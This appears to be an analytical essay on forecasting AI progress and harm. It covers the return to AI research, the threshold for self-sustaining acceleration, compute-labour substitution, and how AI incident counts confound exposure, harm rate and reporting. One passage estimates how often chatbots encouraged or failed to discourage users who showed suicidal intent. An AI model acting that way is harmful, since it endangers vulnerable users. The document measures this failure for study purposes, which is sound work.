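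Collecting more frequent data doesn't help much, because effort and efficiency still rise together. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) gives a rule of thumb that if the logarithms of A and R have a correlation of ρ, n observations are worth only about n(1 − ρ²) for estimating λ and β separately. In the paper's data on US productivity from 1948 to 2014, the correlation was 0.974, so 67 yearly observations were worth about three. The ratio λ/β is easier to estimate, but estimating it by dividing the growth rates can mislead when growth isn't steady. For the chess engine Stockfish, this method gave nearly three times the return that a full model did.

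### Staff, compute and AI assistance have grown together

Research effort combines the work of human researchers, the compute they use for experiments, and the compute that runs AI assistants. If companies choose the cheapest mix of these inputs, an input's share of spending equals the percentage by which total effort rises when that input rises by 1%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore calculate the growth of research effort as an average weighted by spending shares:

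g_R = S_staff × g_staff + S_experiments × g_experiments + S_assistants × g_assistants.

Staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. Because these rates are similar, g_R comes out near ln 3 whatever the weights are. This makes g_R fairly easy to estimate, but it also means the weights can't be inferred from growth data. The weights matter once AI increases one input but not the others. Doubling the work staff can do raises total effort by 23% if staff have a weight of 0.3, and by 62% if they have a weight of 0.7.

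The use of AI assistants has recently departed from the common trend. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding assistants had grown 100-fold in six months. A sharp change in one input lets a forecaster separate its effect from those of the others, but only if that input's share of spending is known, and no company has published that figure for AI assistants. If they made up just 5% of spending over the period, g_R would rise from 1.10 to about 1.50. If efficiency kept growing threefold a year, the estimated return to research would fall from 1 to 0.73.

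Algorithmic efficiency is uncertain for a related reason. Researchers usually infer it from the capability gains that growth in training compute doesn't explain, using the model C = A × T, where C is capability and T is training compute. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme alternative,

C = min(A, T) × T,

in which better algorithms help only when there is enough compute to exploit them. As long as A is below T, both models predict exactly the same capability. If compute stopped growing, capability would keep rising with better algorithms in the usual model, but in the alternative it would eventually stop. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, so the record contains no long pause that would test this. There is some evidence for a milder version of the alternative, because algorithms seem to have improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and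 only 1.5-fold for small ones.

The direction of cause and effect is also unclear. Erdil and colleagues note that organisations may put more effort into a field when it looks promising, so rapid progress can cause high research spending as well as result from it.

### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues call acceleration self-sustaining if AI systems are enough to keep speeding up progress in AI capabilities without growth in outside inputs such as staff and training compute. The condition for it follows from the growth equation above. Let c be the number of points by which a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rises when the natural logarithm of algorithmic efficiency rises by one, which is a 2.7-fold improvement. Let p be the proportional rise in research effort from one more ECI point. With staff and compute held constant, research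 effort grows only because AI improves, so g_R = p × c × g_A. Putting this into the growth equation gives

d(ln g_A)/dt = (λpc − β) g_A.

Growth speeds up if the bracket is positive, which means that

(λ/β) × p × c > 1.

The condition is a product of three elasticities, each the percentage change in one quantity for a 1% change in another. It contains λ and β only as the ratio λ/β, so a forecaster can find out whether progress would accelerate by itself without estimating the two parameters separately. Finding out how fast it would accelerate does require separate estimates.

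Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1 and c at 6.5, so p has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means one more ECI point would have to make research about 15% more productive. They compare this threshold with a rough estimate of p to date. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's engineers later reported a fourfold productivity gain from using Claude. If all of that gain came from the 16 points, p is (ln 4)/16, or about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

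| Input | Value used | Basis | What companies could publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of algorithmic efficiency | Threefold a year | Estimate from 2024, for the first stage of training | Training compute of models since 2024 |
| Growth of staff | Threefold a year | Total headcounts, which include people outside research | Staff by role and seniority |
| Growth of experimental compute | Threefold a year | Growth in the world's AI chips | Spending on experiments over time |
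| Growth of compute for AI assistants | Left out | Assumed to have had a small share of spending | Spending on AI assistance over time |
| ECI points per 2.7-fold rise in efficiency (c) | 6.5 | Regression of ECI on training compute | Efficiency at several sizes of model |
| Research effort per ECI point (p) | Unknown, roughly 9% | Engineers' own estimates | Randomised trials with models of different capability |

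Cunningham and colleagues consider c the best measured of the three terms, though its value depends on the assumption that better algorithms and more compute raise capability in the same way. They say there is almost no evidence on p.

The comparison between the 15% threshold and the rough estimate of 9% isn't robust. Published estimates of growth in algorithmic efficiency range from 1.5-fold a year, for small models, to tenfold. If efficiency grew tenfold a year while research effort still grew threefold, the return to research would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the rough estimate. On the other hand, the 9% estimate assumes that a gain in engineers' productivity raises total research effort by the same proportion. If staff have a weight of one third in that effort, a fourfold gain in their productivity raises the total by only 59%, which reduces the estimate to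 3% per point.

The 9% is also an average over 16 points, and p has probably been rising. For example, if the first doubling of productivity took 12 points and the second took 4, the latest figure would be about 17% per point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that acceleration isn't yet self-sustaining but could become so soon. This is a reasonable reading of their central figures, but the uncertainty in the inputs is easily large enough to reverse it.

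A check based on spending shares suggests a lower p than the more optimistic figures do. If a company chooses its inputs to minimise cost, p equals the share of research spending used to run AI assistants, multiplied by the value of a more capable assistant relative to more copies of the same one. An older study of this trade-off implies a multiplier of 0.15 to 0.3. Even at 0.3, assistants would have to account for about half of all research spending before p reached 0.15. But the multiplier is a ratio of results from two studies that used different tasks and models, so it is little more than a guess for current systems.

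### A calibration on the edge of the threshold

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses a different model and also finds that the return to research matters most. He divides AI research into tasks that AI systems can do and tasks that only people can do. For acceleration to sustain itself, AI systems must take over the remaining human tasks fast enough that those tasks don't hold back research. The amount of work AI systems do with a given amount of compute must also grow fast enough, since otherwise a fixed supply of AI labour is spread over more and more tasks.

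Tadepalli expresses both requirements as returns that must exceed 1. His best estimates are 3.45 for the takeover of tasks (95% range 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Both requirements were met in 49% of 200,000 simulations with randomly drawn inputs. He warns that the 49% isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion, because he chose the input ranges to cover the published evidence and the data are too noisy to support a precise figure.

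The return on efficiency is another ratio of growth rates, 0.92/0.86, so it also assumes steady growth. The main problem is the numerator, the growth rate of efficiency. Tadepalli calculates that learning its true value would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether both requirements hold. Learning the true growth rate of METR's time horizons, the best-known capability record, would remove almost none, although the calculation uses horizons to estimate how quickly AI takes over tasks. In his model, extending that record would therefore do very little to settle the question.

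Tadepalli counts only the compute that runs AI researchers. He leaves out the possibility that a shortage of compute for experiments would limit their progress.

### Can more researchers make up for less compute?

AI could supply millions of extra researchers and still speed up progress very little if every idea needs an expensive experiment. Economists measure how easily researchers and compute can replace each other with the elasticity of substitution. Here, it is the percentage by which companies increase their ratio of compute to staff when salaries rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. If the elasticity is above 1, researchers and compute are substitutes, and a large increase in one can make up for a shortage of the other. If it is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input limits progress.

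Suppose research labour and compute start with equal weight, and AI multiplies the labour by 100 while compute stays the same. Research effort rises 35-fold if the elasticity of substitution between them is 2.58, less than twofold if it is 0.5, and not at all if it is zero.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries over this period, and the companies used much more of it per employee. In a model where the amount of compute is what matters, the estimated elasticity was 2.58 (standard error 0.34), so compute and labor appeared to be strong substitutes.

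They also tried a model in which researchers need experiments close in size to the best current models. As those models grew, the cost of such an experiment rose faster than salaries, but the companies still shifted their spending away from staff. This model gave an elasticity of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in theory, but the estimate is consistent with zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

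The standard errors are small, but each is correct only if its model is correct, and the two models lead to different conclusions about whether an explosion driven by software alone is plausible. The data offer little help in choosing between the models because compute prices fell while training compute rose, which makes the two trends hard to separate. Whitfill and Wu say it isn't obvious which model is right.

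The data on research compute are the weakest part. No company publishes its research compute, so Whitfill and Wu took the ratio from a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied it to every company and year. This assumes that the number of large experiments a company had enough compute to run never changed, though that number is one of the two inputs in the experiments model. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, which helps explain why the model appears to fit so well (its R² is 0.98).

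One alternative way of calculating compute prices lowered the elasticity in the compute model from 2.58 to 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10, although Whitfill and Wu describe their results as qualitatively similar under other assumptions. The lower estimate is just within the range for complements (below 1), so even the compute model doesn't reliably show that researchers can replace compute.

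### Crossing the threshold looks like ordinary acceleration

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) explains why, near the threshold, forecasters can't rely on the capability curve instead of these estimates to show that feedback has become self-sustaining.

His model compares two effects of a small improvement in AI. The improvement makes later research more productive, after a delay and with some loss along the way, but it also uses up an idea, which makes the next improvement harder. Dividing the strength of the first effect by the strength of the second gives a reproduction number, N, similar to the one epidemiologists use for infections. An improvement grows over successive rounds of development if N is above 1 and fades if N is below 1. In the simple model used here, N is the same product, (λ/β) × p × c.

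Near the threshold, the effect of a small extra improvement grows or shrinks at a yearly rate of approximately

s = k(N − 1) / (1 + kNτ),

where τ is the delay before an improvement in AI raises research productivity, and k is the rate at which the improvement would fade without feedback. In the earlier example k was λg_R, or 0.46 a year. Burtsev uses a delay of half a year. If N is 1.1, s is then 0.037 a year, and the extra improvement takes about 19 years to double. If N is 0.9, s is −0.038, and it takes about 18 years to halve.

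Suppose a breakthrough raises capability by 10% above its previous path. Two years later, the lead would be about 10.8% if N is 1.1 and 9.3% if N is 0.9. METR's recent horizon estimates couldn't distinguish the two, because their confidence intervals are at least two doublings wide. Faster research would make the difference appear sooner, but the lead's growth rate can't exceed (ln N)/τ. With N at 1.1 and a delay τ of half a year, the lead would take at least 3.6 years to double.

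The slope of a capability curve can mislead in either direction about the strength of feedback. In Burtsev's basic model, more staff or compute speeds up progress without changing N, so a steep curve may come entirely from growing investment. Feedback can also make a large difference without becoming self-sustaining. In one illustrative simulation, N stays below 1 throughout, yet feedback shortens the time to reach a capability level representing artificial general intelligence from 24 years to about 21.

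N may also fall back below 1 as the ideas within one approach to AI run out, so self-sustaining acceleration could begin and end without being obvious from the curve. Existing data don't separately identify the strength of feedback and the rate at which ideas get harder to find, so Burtsev chose his simulation parameters to show different possibilities. The simulated dates are therefore not forecasts, but the result about slow growth near the threshold doesn't depend on those dates.

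### What experiments and automation indices add

Direct studies of AI assistance can supply information that trends can't. A study can randomly assign researchers to work with or without AI, so that only their access to AI varies. Such a study measures uplift, the gain in productivity from using AI.

The evidence so far is mixed, and most of it comes from people's own estimates. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Joel Becker and colleagues in which AI tools made experienced open-source developers less productive. In a METR survey published in May 2026, technical workers estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's engineers estimated about four times, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. Anthropic also reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024,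 but research progress doesn't necessarily increase in proportion to the amount of code.

These figures probably show a rising trend. They don't give a value for p, because the studies compare AI with no AI, or the present with the past, and p is the gain from one more point of capability. An experiment could measure p by giving researchers models with different ECI scores, but the scores would need to be far apart. Suppose the time that similar tasks take typically varies by a factor of 2.7, and the aim is to tell a 9% gain per point from a 15% gain with a standard error half as large as the difference. The experiment would then take about 2,200 tasks in each group if the models were one point apart, and about 35 if they were eight points apart. The wider comparison would give only the average gain over those eight points, so it could miss a recent increase.

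Even a precise trial would measure only individual productivity, and a company may not progress much faster if its researchers then have to queue for compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies randomly assign different amounts of labour and experimental compute to research teams. This would be expensive, although AI could replace some of the human labour. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Their answers would be guesses, but they would bear directly on the question Whitfill and Wu couldn't answer from prices.

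Automation indices measure the share of research work that AI already does. Anthropic's index covers 378 categories of research and development work, weighted by the staff time they take. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude led 26% of this work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models rated the work, and "led" includes work done under human supervision. The company published only overall shares, so Tadepalli couldn't use the index to estimate how quickly AI was taking over longer or harder tasks.

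Even with a perfectly accurate index, we would still need a model to estimate how automation affects research progress. Suppose AI could do 26% of tasks without help, at no cost and in unlimited quantity, while people did the rest. In Tadepalli's model, the maximum increase in research effort depends on the elasticity of substitution, which describes how well more work on one task can make up for less work on another. The maximum is 1.35-fold if tasks can't substitute for one another, 2.2-fold at his central value for the elasticity, and 5.9-fold at the top of his range. The index can't be used to determine which of these estimates is right.

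Researchers can also measure what AI research achieves for a given amount of money. A METR study that Cunningham and colleagues describe had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train as quickly as possible. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors needed about $2,500 of labour for each further 1% of speed, and their returns diminished much more slowly. The agents' result comes from a single run on one narrow problem, so it is weak evidence about AI research in general, but repeating the test with each new generation of models would show whether better AI systems can keep finding improvements after the easy ones have gone. An uplift trial can't show this, because it measures how much AI helps today and not how much harder the next improvement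 will be.

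## What do counts of AI incidents reveal about the rate of harm?

Capability scores at least come from tests of the AI systems themselves. A count of incidents depends partly on the systems, but also on how much people use them and how often somebody reports the harm. For any period,

expected count = exposure × harm rate × reporting probability.

The harm rate is the expected number of harmful events per unit of exposure, and the reporting probability is the chance that a harmful event enters the database.

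Counts alone determine only the product of these three factors. Suppose a database's yearly total rises from 100 to 360, a 3.6-fold increase. Two of many possible explanations are:

| Factor | First explanation | Second explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | × 2 | × 3 |
| Reporting probability | × 1.5 | × 1.5 |
| Harm rate | × 1.2 | × 0.8 |
| Count | × 3.6 | × 3.6 |

On the first explanation each use of AI became 20% more dangerous, and on the second it became 20% safer.

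Incident counts alone cannot determine the rate of harm, because doubling the harm rate and halving the reporting probability in every year would leave every expected count unchanged. Random variation contributes little to this problem. If both totals are Poisson counts, the 95% interval for the increase in reported incidents runs from about 2.9-fold to 4.5-fold. A larger database would narrow that interval, but separating the harm rate from the reporting probability requires data other than incident counts.

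Outside estimates of exposure and reporting help only if they are fairly accurate. If each could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, the combined error is a factor of about 1.8. An estimated 20% rise in the harm rate could then be anything from a fall of about 30% to a doubling.

Under-reporting distorts an estimated trend only when the percentage of harmful events reported changes over time. A database that records 1% of harmful events every year has the same growth rate as one that records all of them.

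### What counts as an opportunity for harm?

To calculate a rate, a forecaster has to choose what to divide by. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, compares the options in several fields. For driverless cars, miles driven is an obvious choice and companies can measure it. For deepfakes (AI-generated video, images or audio that imitate real people), the denominator could be the number of fakes produced, the number of people who see them, or the number of situations in which a fake could do damage. Nobody records any of these. Nearly all the largest American companies use software to track job applicants, but they don't have to disclose how many hiring decisions AI influences.

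A hospital could plausibly calculate its rate of AI harm per model output, per clinical decision that a model informed, or per patient encounter in which a model was active. The choice of denominator can determine whether the rate rises or falls. Suppose harmful events rise by 50% while encounters involving AI rise by 20% and AI-informed decisions double. Harm per encounter has then risen by 25%, but harm per decision has fallen by 25%.

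Santoro thinks hospitals could count AI-assisted decisions if electronic health records marked them, which most don't. Even then, determining whether AI caused the harm would require comparing the rate of harm with the rate among similar patients treated without AI.

### Why the chance of a report changes

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) lists six stages an event must pass through before it appears in a public database. Someone must be able to detect the harm, recognise it as a failure of AI, record it and disclose that record. The database must then pick up the report, and the event must fit the database's definition of an incident.

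The probabilities at these stages multiply. If 80% of events pass each stage, about 26% enter the database. If the pass rate at each stage rises to 85%, about 38% enter, and the count rises by 44% with no change in exposure or in the harm rate.

Sudden, dramatic events with English-speaking victims are much more likely to be reported than slow or diffuse ones. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country. Journalists might never hear about such a case.

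The AI Incident Database also depends on how much time its contributors can spare. By mid-2026 it had received 5,866 submissions, of which 4,932 came from 123 named people. Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian (2024), in *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism*, found that fewer reports entered the database in 2022, which they attribute to limited data collection, not to a fall in incidents. Reports increased sharply in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. A forecaster who used the number of reports to measure harm would have concluded that AI became safer in 2022 and much more dangerous in 2023.

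The OECD's monitor can count the same incident more than once. Its software groups news articles within a rolling four-day window, so it can record an article that appears a week later as a separate incident. In the equation, double counting has the same effect as a higher reporting probability.

Epidemiologists sometimes estimate how many cases they have missed by comparing two lists. Suppose one database holds 60 incidents, another holds 40, and 24 appear in both. The first database contains 24 of the second's 40, or 60%, which suggests a true total of 60/0.6 = 100. This works only if appearing on one list doesn't make an event more likely to appear on the other. Because the two main AI incident databases both rely on the press, the method would tend to underestimate the total.

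### A test against California's collision reports

In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (April 2026), Abraham, Chen and colleagues tried to remove these distortions statistically. They estimated how many recent incidents had yet to appear in the count, divided the count by a measure of exposure, and adjusted for media attention. They then assigned each month to one of six phases from epidemiology, from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated".

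One study used data on driverless vehicles to check its results. It took 75 vehicle incidents from the AI Incident Database, covering July 2014 to February 2025, and compared the monthly counts from 2019 onwards with the collisions that companies must report to California's Department of Motor Vehicles. The database had between zero and four incidents a month, whereas the department received up to 22 reports.

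The two series barely moved together, with a correlation of 0.123, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no linear relationship. Shifting the press series by two months, to allow for slow coverage, raised the correlation only to 0.199, which was still not statistically significant.

The phases agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with the 9.7% that chance would produce. Cohen's kappa expresses this as a share of the possible improvement on chance:

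κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

Small counts explain part of this poor result. Suppose collisions averaged ten a month with a standard deviation of five, and journalists covered a random 7% of them. The correlation would be only about 0.4, even though the chance of coverage never changed. In 46 months the press series had no incidents at all, and those months could not match the collision record, which had at least one collision in every month. (Abraham and colleagues give the overlap as 85 months, although January 2019 to February 2025 is 74.)

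The two records also cover different events. The press series includes incidents outside California and incidents involving Tesla cars under human supervision. The low correlation therefore doesn't measure how much of the mismatch comes from journalists' choices, though it is good evidence that press counts are a poor substitute for collision reports.

The record of Cruise, a robotaxi company, is clearer evidence of distortion. Cruise suspended its operations in October 2023, after one of its cars struck and dragged a pedestrian, and its reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. The press series did not show this fall. Its average level of vehicle incidents was higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before, as media coverage increased, though the rise wasn't statistically significant.

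### Did the vehicles become safer?

Abraham and colleagues used California's mileage data to calculate an incident rate for December 2020 to November 2024. The database had 39 vehicle incidents in that period, and the companies drove 23.4 million autonomous miles, which gives 1.67 incidents per million miles. The rate fell by an average of 0.023 incidents per million miles each month.

The p-value for this trend was 0.274. If the true rate had been constant, random variation would have produced a slope at least this steep, in either direction, about 27% of the time. The 95% interval for the change over the four years runs from a fall of about 3.1 incidents per million miles to a rise of about 0.9. The average rate was only 1.67, so the data are compatible with either a very large improvement or a substantial deterioration.

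Abraham and colleagues nonetheless take the direction of the trend as a sign that the incident counts reflect growing deployment rather than growing risk. The evidence for this is weak because their denominator covers only California, while the incidents come from several places. Expansion into other states could therefore raise the apparent rate without any change in safety.

The trend in the raw counts also depends on the choice of date. When Abraham and colleagues counted incidents by the date they happened, the count increased by about 44% every 37 months over the whole period. An earlier version of the count, which used report dates, had a declining trend.

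They conclude that statistical models of press counts can't determine the phase, but that experts who know the industry can. To demonstrate this, they read the incident reports and picked out three turning points: Waymo's arrival on California's roads, Cruise's arrival and Cruise's withdrawal. This is a sensible use of the database, but it wasn't a blind test, and it assumes that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, so that changes in the count mostly reflect miles driven. That assumption makes exposure easier to infer, but it rules out the change in harm rate that a regulator would want to detect.

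### Can GitHub stars stand in for deepfake use?

Deepfakes have no equivalent of a mileage record, so Abraham and colleagues built a substitute index from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Users can star a project, much like bookmarking it. The index adds up the stars of eight popular projects for making deepfakes or cloning voices, and halves each star's weight every 24 months because old tools fall out of use.

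Their regression predicts the number of incidents μ in month t from

ln μ = a + b₁t + b₂t² + b₃ × searches + ln(exposure),

where "searches" is an index of Google searches for "deepfake". The last term makes the predicted count double when the index of stars doubles. The difference between the logarithms of the actual and predicted counts is then the measure of "excess risk".

Using 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025, they found that excess risk rose in March 2022 and stayed at the higher level for 43 months. The shift still appeared when they changed the half-life, although its date moved to as early as September 2021. They link the shift to the release of two face-swapping tools, Roop and FaceFusion. Yet in their own list of tools, Roop went viral in 2023, when the raw counts also surged.

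GitHub stars measure interest among programmers, not how many fakes people make, and they leave out commercial apps whose code isn't on GitHub. If the number of fakes per star tripled, the estimated harm per unit of exposure would triple too, even if each fake was as harmful as before.

A more basic difficulty is that the regression's time terms, b₁ and b₂, completely absorb the logarithm of exposure if it follows a straight line or a parabola over time. Excess risk is then the same however fast exposure grew. Most changes to the half-life still produce a fairly smooth curve, so it isn't surprising that the main result holds under them. The time terms would also absorb a steady rise in the harm rate, so excess risk can't show whether one occurred.

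The adjustment for publicity is uncertain as well. A rise in searches of one standard deviation was associated with 88% more incidents, but the 95% interval runs from 15% fewer to about four times as many. Incidents also cause some of the searches. When a fake of a celebrity spreads, people look up the term, so adjusting for searches may remove some of the harm from the estimate along with the publicity.

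In the last eight months of the record, incidents reached their highest level, 13.2 a month, but excess risk was close to its average because the number of stars had also grown. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether deepfakes had become less harmful relative to their use or the index had simply grown faster than the incidents. Stars are too weak a proxy for use to settle this. The analysis does support the more modest claim that recorded deepfake incidents rose in 2022 or 2023 and stayed higher, but the raw counts already show that.

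### Estimating harm and use separately

Mengesha and colleagues start with a narrow question and use whatever public data they can find to estimate harm and exposure in two successive periods. Incident databases provide only a lower limit on harm. When exposure is rising, they call the trend "escalating" if harm per unit of exposure is also rising and "mitigating" if it is falling. When exposure is falling, they call the trend "concentrating" if harm per unit is rising and "receding" if it is also falling. If the data can't support any of these labels, they call the trend "unclassifiable".

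Mengesha and colleagues' main example concerns Americans who talk to chatbots about suicide or self-harm. They count a conversation as harmful if the chatbot encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied that share to estimates of weekly American users of all chatbots, which rose from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million by December 2025. They then applied failure rates based on OpenAI's tests of difficult conversations: 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% afterwards.

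| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | × 6 |

Harm rose, but use rose faster, so the classification is "mitigating". Database entries rose six-fold, so the reporting probability rose 3.6-fold if the other estimates are right. Only six of the twelve entries for 2025 describe individual cases. The others are safety tests and general accounts of a pattern, one of which covers many thousands of people.

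Mengesha and colleagues also calculate how likely each classification is. They allow each harm estimate to be wrong by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. Under those assumptions, there is about an 82% chance that harm per conversation fell. The probabilities they report are more cautious, at 58.6% for "mitigating", 31.6% for "unclassifiable" and 9.8% for "escalating", because their method moves some probability to "unclassifiable" whenever a trend's direction is in doubt.

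This calculation treats the errors in harm and exposure as independent, even though the harm figure is the exposure figure multiplied by the failure rate. Any error in the number of users therefore cancels out of the harm per conversation, apart from a small effect on how the months are weighted. The conclusion depends almost entirely on whether OpenAI's test results describe real conversations with its own and other companies' chatbots. Mengesha and colleagues point out that some models become less reliable in long conversations, and that many of the best-known deaths involved teenagers, whom the averages may not represent.

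Their vehicle example is stronger because federal rules require companies to report certain crashes. Reports involving automated driving systems rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, while estimated mileage rose from 57 million to 187 million. Crashes per million miles therefore fell from about 9.4 to 5.4.

The mileage for 2025 is a rough estimate, based on Waymo's published milestones and an assumption about its share of the industry's miles. Mengesha and colleagues averaged two shares, 49% and 68%, which would separately give rates of about 4.4 and 7.5 crashes per million miles. Both rates are below the 2024 rate, so the rate falls whichever share is used.

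They declined to classify the trend in deepfake investment scams. Complaints to the FBI about investment fraud of all kinds rose from about 48,000 to 73,000, but nobody knows how many scams people encountered. By one estimate, only about 5% of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government body or a consumer organisation. Leaving the trend unclassified seems more justified than relying on a proxy as weak as GitHub stars.

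### How recent months fill in

Even a perfect measure of exposure wouldn't help if the latest incidents hadn't reached the database yet. Estimating the eventual count from an incomplete one is called nowcasting. If F(d) is the share of eventually recorded incidents that appear within d days, the simplest nowcast is

estimated final count = count so far / F(d).

For vehicle incidents, Abraham and colleagues fitted a log-normal distribution to the delays, which means the logarithm of the delay follows a bell curve. The median delay is about 17 days, but the distribution has a very long tail. The table applies their fit to a steady 100 incidents in each period.

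| Time since the incidents | Already in the database | Multiplier for the nowcast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 59 | 1.71 |
| 3 months | 74 | 1.35 |
| 6 months | 82 | 1.22 |
| 1 year | 88 | 1.13 |
| 2 years | 93 | 1.08 |

Without a correction, a steady rate of incidents would seem to have fallen by more than a third in the past two years.

The correction also magnifies random variation. Six recorded incidents from a month ago give a corrected estimate of about ten, with a standard error of about four. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues allow a multiplier of up to five for the newest month, so one extra report can add five incidents to the estimate.

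A nowcast assumes that new incidents reach the database as quickly as old ones did. That has not been true of deepfakes. Some incidents from before 2019 took years to appear, while the median delay since 2021 is one day. If 80% of incidents now appear within a month but the forecaster still assumes 59%, the nowcast will be more than a third too high, which will look like a sudden increase in harm. Estimating the new delays takes time, because an incident that happened three months ago can't yet have a recorded delay of a year.

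Nowcasting adjusts the count for incidents that will enter the database later, but not for those that nobody ever reports, so the adjusted count is still the product of exposure, harm rate and reporting probability.

### Contagion or a rising background?

Some incidents may cause others. A successful deepfake scam, for instance, could inspire imitators. The usual model for this is the Hawkes process, named after the statistician Alan Hawkes, in which every event temporarily raises the rate of further events:

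λ(t) = μ + Σ nβe^(−β(t − tᵢ)).

Here μ is the background rate, the sum covers all earlier events at times tᵢ, and β determines how quickly their influence fades. The branching ratio n is the average number of events that each event triggers directly. If n is 0.5, each background event leads on average to one further event in total, because the events it triggers can trigger others (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 and so on).

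Contagion makes events bunch together, so monthly counts vary more than they would in a Poisson process. Over long enough intervals, the variance of the counts divided by their mean approaches

1/(1 − n)².

A Poisson process has a ratio of 1. An analyst who assumes a constant background can therefore estimate n from the observed ratio.

A rising background rate also increases the variance of the counts. Suppose incidents never trigger each other, but their expected number rises steadily from 2 a month to 18. The average is 10 and the expected numbers have a variance of about 21, so the ratio of the counts' variance to their mean is 1 + 21/10, or 3.1. Solving 1/(1 − n)² = 3.1 gives a branching ratio of about 0.44. The analyst would wrongly conclude that earlier incidents caused about 44% of incidents.

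This mistake would affect both policy and forecasts. With n at 0.44, preventing one background incident would seem to prevent 1.8 incidents in total. The fitted model would also predict that the count will fall towards its average of 10 a month, although the true rate has reached 18 and is still rising.

A more careful analyst would let the background rate change over time and look for extra events shortly after each incident. If the background can rise and fall within a few weeks, it can explain almost any cluster without contagion, but if it can change only slowly, a rapid rise may look like contagion. A short record can't determine how fast the background should be allowed to change. Abraham and colleagues considered Hawkes models but rejected them because their data were too sparse.

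The 75 vehicle incidents generated 565 reports, because a serious crash leads to many news articles. When incidents were counted by the date they occurred, the variance of the monthly totals was only 1.2 times their mean, which corresponds to a branching ratio of about 0.09. Abraham and colleagues also cite variance-to-mean ratios of 12 or more, apparently for counts based on reports. A ratio of 12 would correspond to a branching ratio of 0.71, but this would describe contagion among news articles rather than crashes.

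Counting each incident once doesn't fully correct for media attention, because a prominent case may lead journalists to look for similar ones. Later incidents would then be more likely to be reported, even if the rate of harm stayed the same. Incident dates alone can't show whether reports cluster for this reason or because one incident makes others more likely.

### What a forecast of incident counts predicts

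One public forecast, which began as a hackathon project, extends the AI Incident Database's yearly totals to 2030. At its core is a Poisson regression with a hinge at 2021:

ln(expected count) = a + bt + c × max(0, t − 2021).

The logarithm of the count grows at the rate b until 2021 and at b + c afterwards. The forecasters set this changepoint themselves, after noticing that counts had increased more quickly from about that year. The full model adds some flexible curves, gives recent years more weight and prevents the projected total from falling.

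The median forecast rises from 302 incidents in 2025 to 1,902 in 2030, or about 44% a year. The 90% interval for 2030 is roughly 1,250 to 2,500. The forecasters describe this as a 6- to 11-fold increase, starting from 215, their table's total for 2024. The increase from their 2025 forecast is about 4- to 8-fold.

The forecasters tested the model by predicting each year from 2022 to 2024 using only earlier data. Its predictions were 91, 120 and 204, compared with actual totals of 98, 149 and 215. The average error was about 16 incidents, compared with 26 for a simple baseline, though every prediction was too low. The 90% intervals contained all three totals, but the forecasters had adjusted the width of the intervals using those same three years. Even without that adjustment, intervals with only a 70% chance of containing each year's total would contain all three about a third of the time.

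Early evidence is consistent with the near-term forecast. The database grew from 1,200 incidents in mid-October 2025 to 1,460 by mid-2026, a pace of very roughly 400 a year. The forecast for 2026 was 438. Some of the added incidents will have been older ones that editors had only just recorded.

Long-range forecasts depend heavily on the few totals after the hinge, including the one for 2022, when data collection was limited. Recorded incidents rose from 98 in 2022 to 215 in 2024, or 48% a year. At that rate, there would be about 2,270 in 2030. If fuller collection had found 130 incidents in 2022, the growth rate would have been 29% a year and the 2030 forecast about 970.

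The choice of model can be just as important. Abraham and colleagues applied three standard forecasting methods to the same monthly counts of deepfake incidents and got projections of 2.6, 8.8 and 16.4 incidents a month for the following year.

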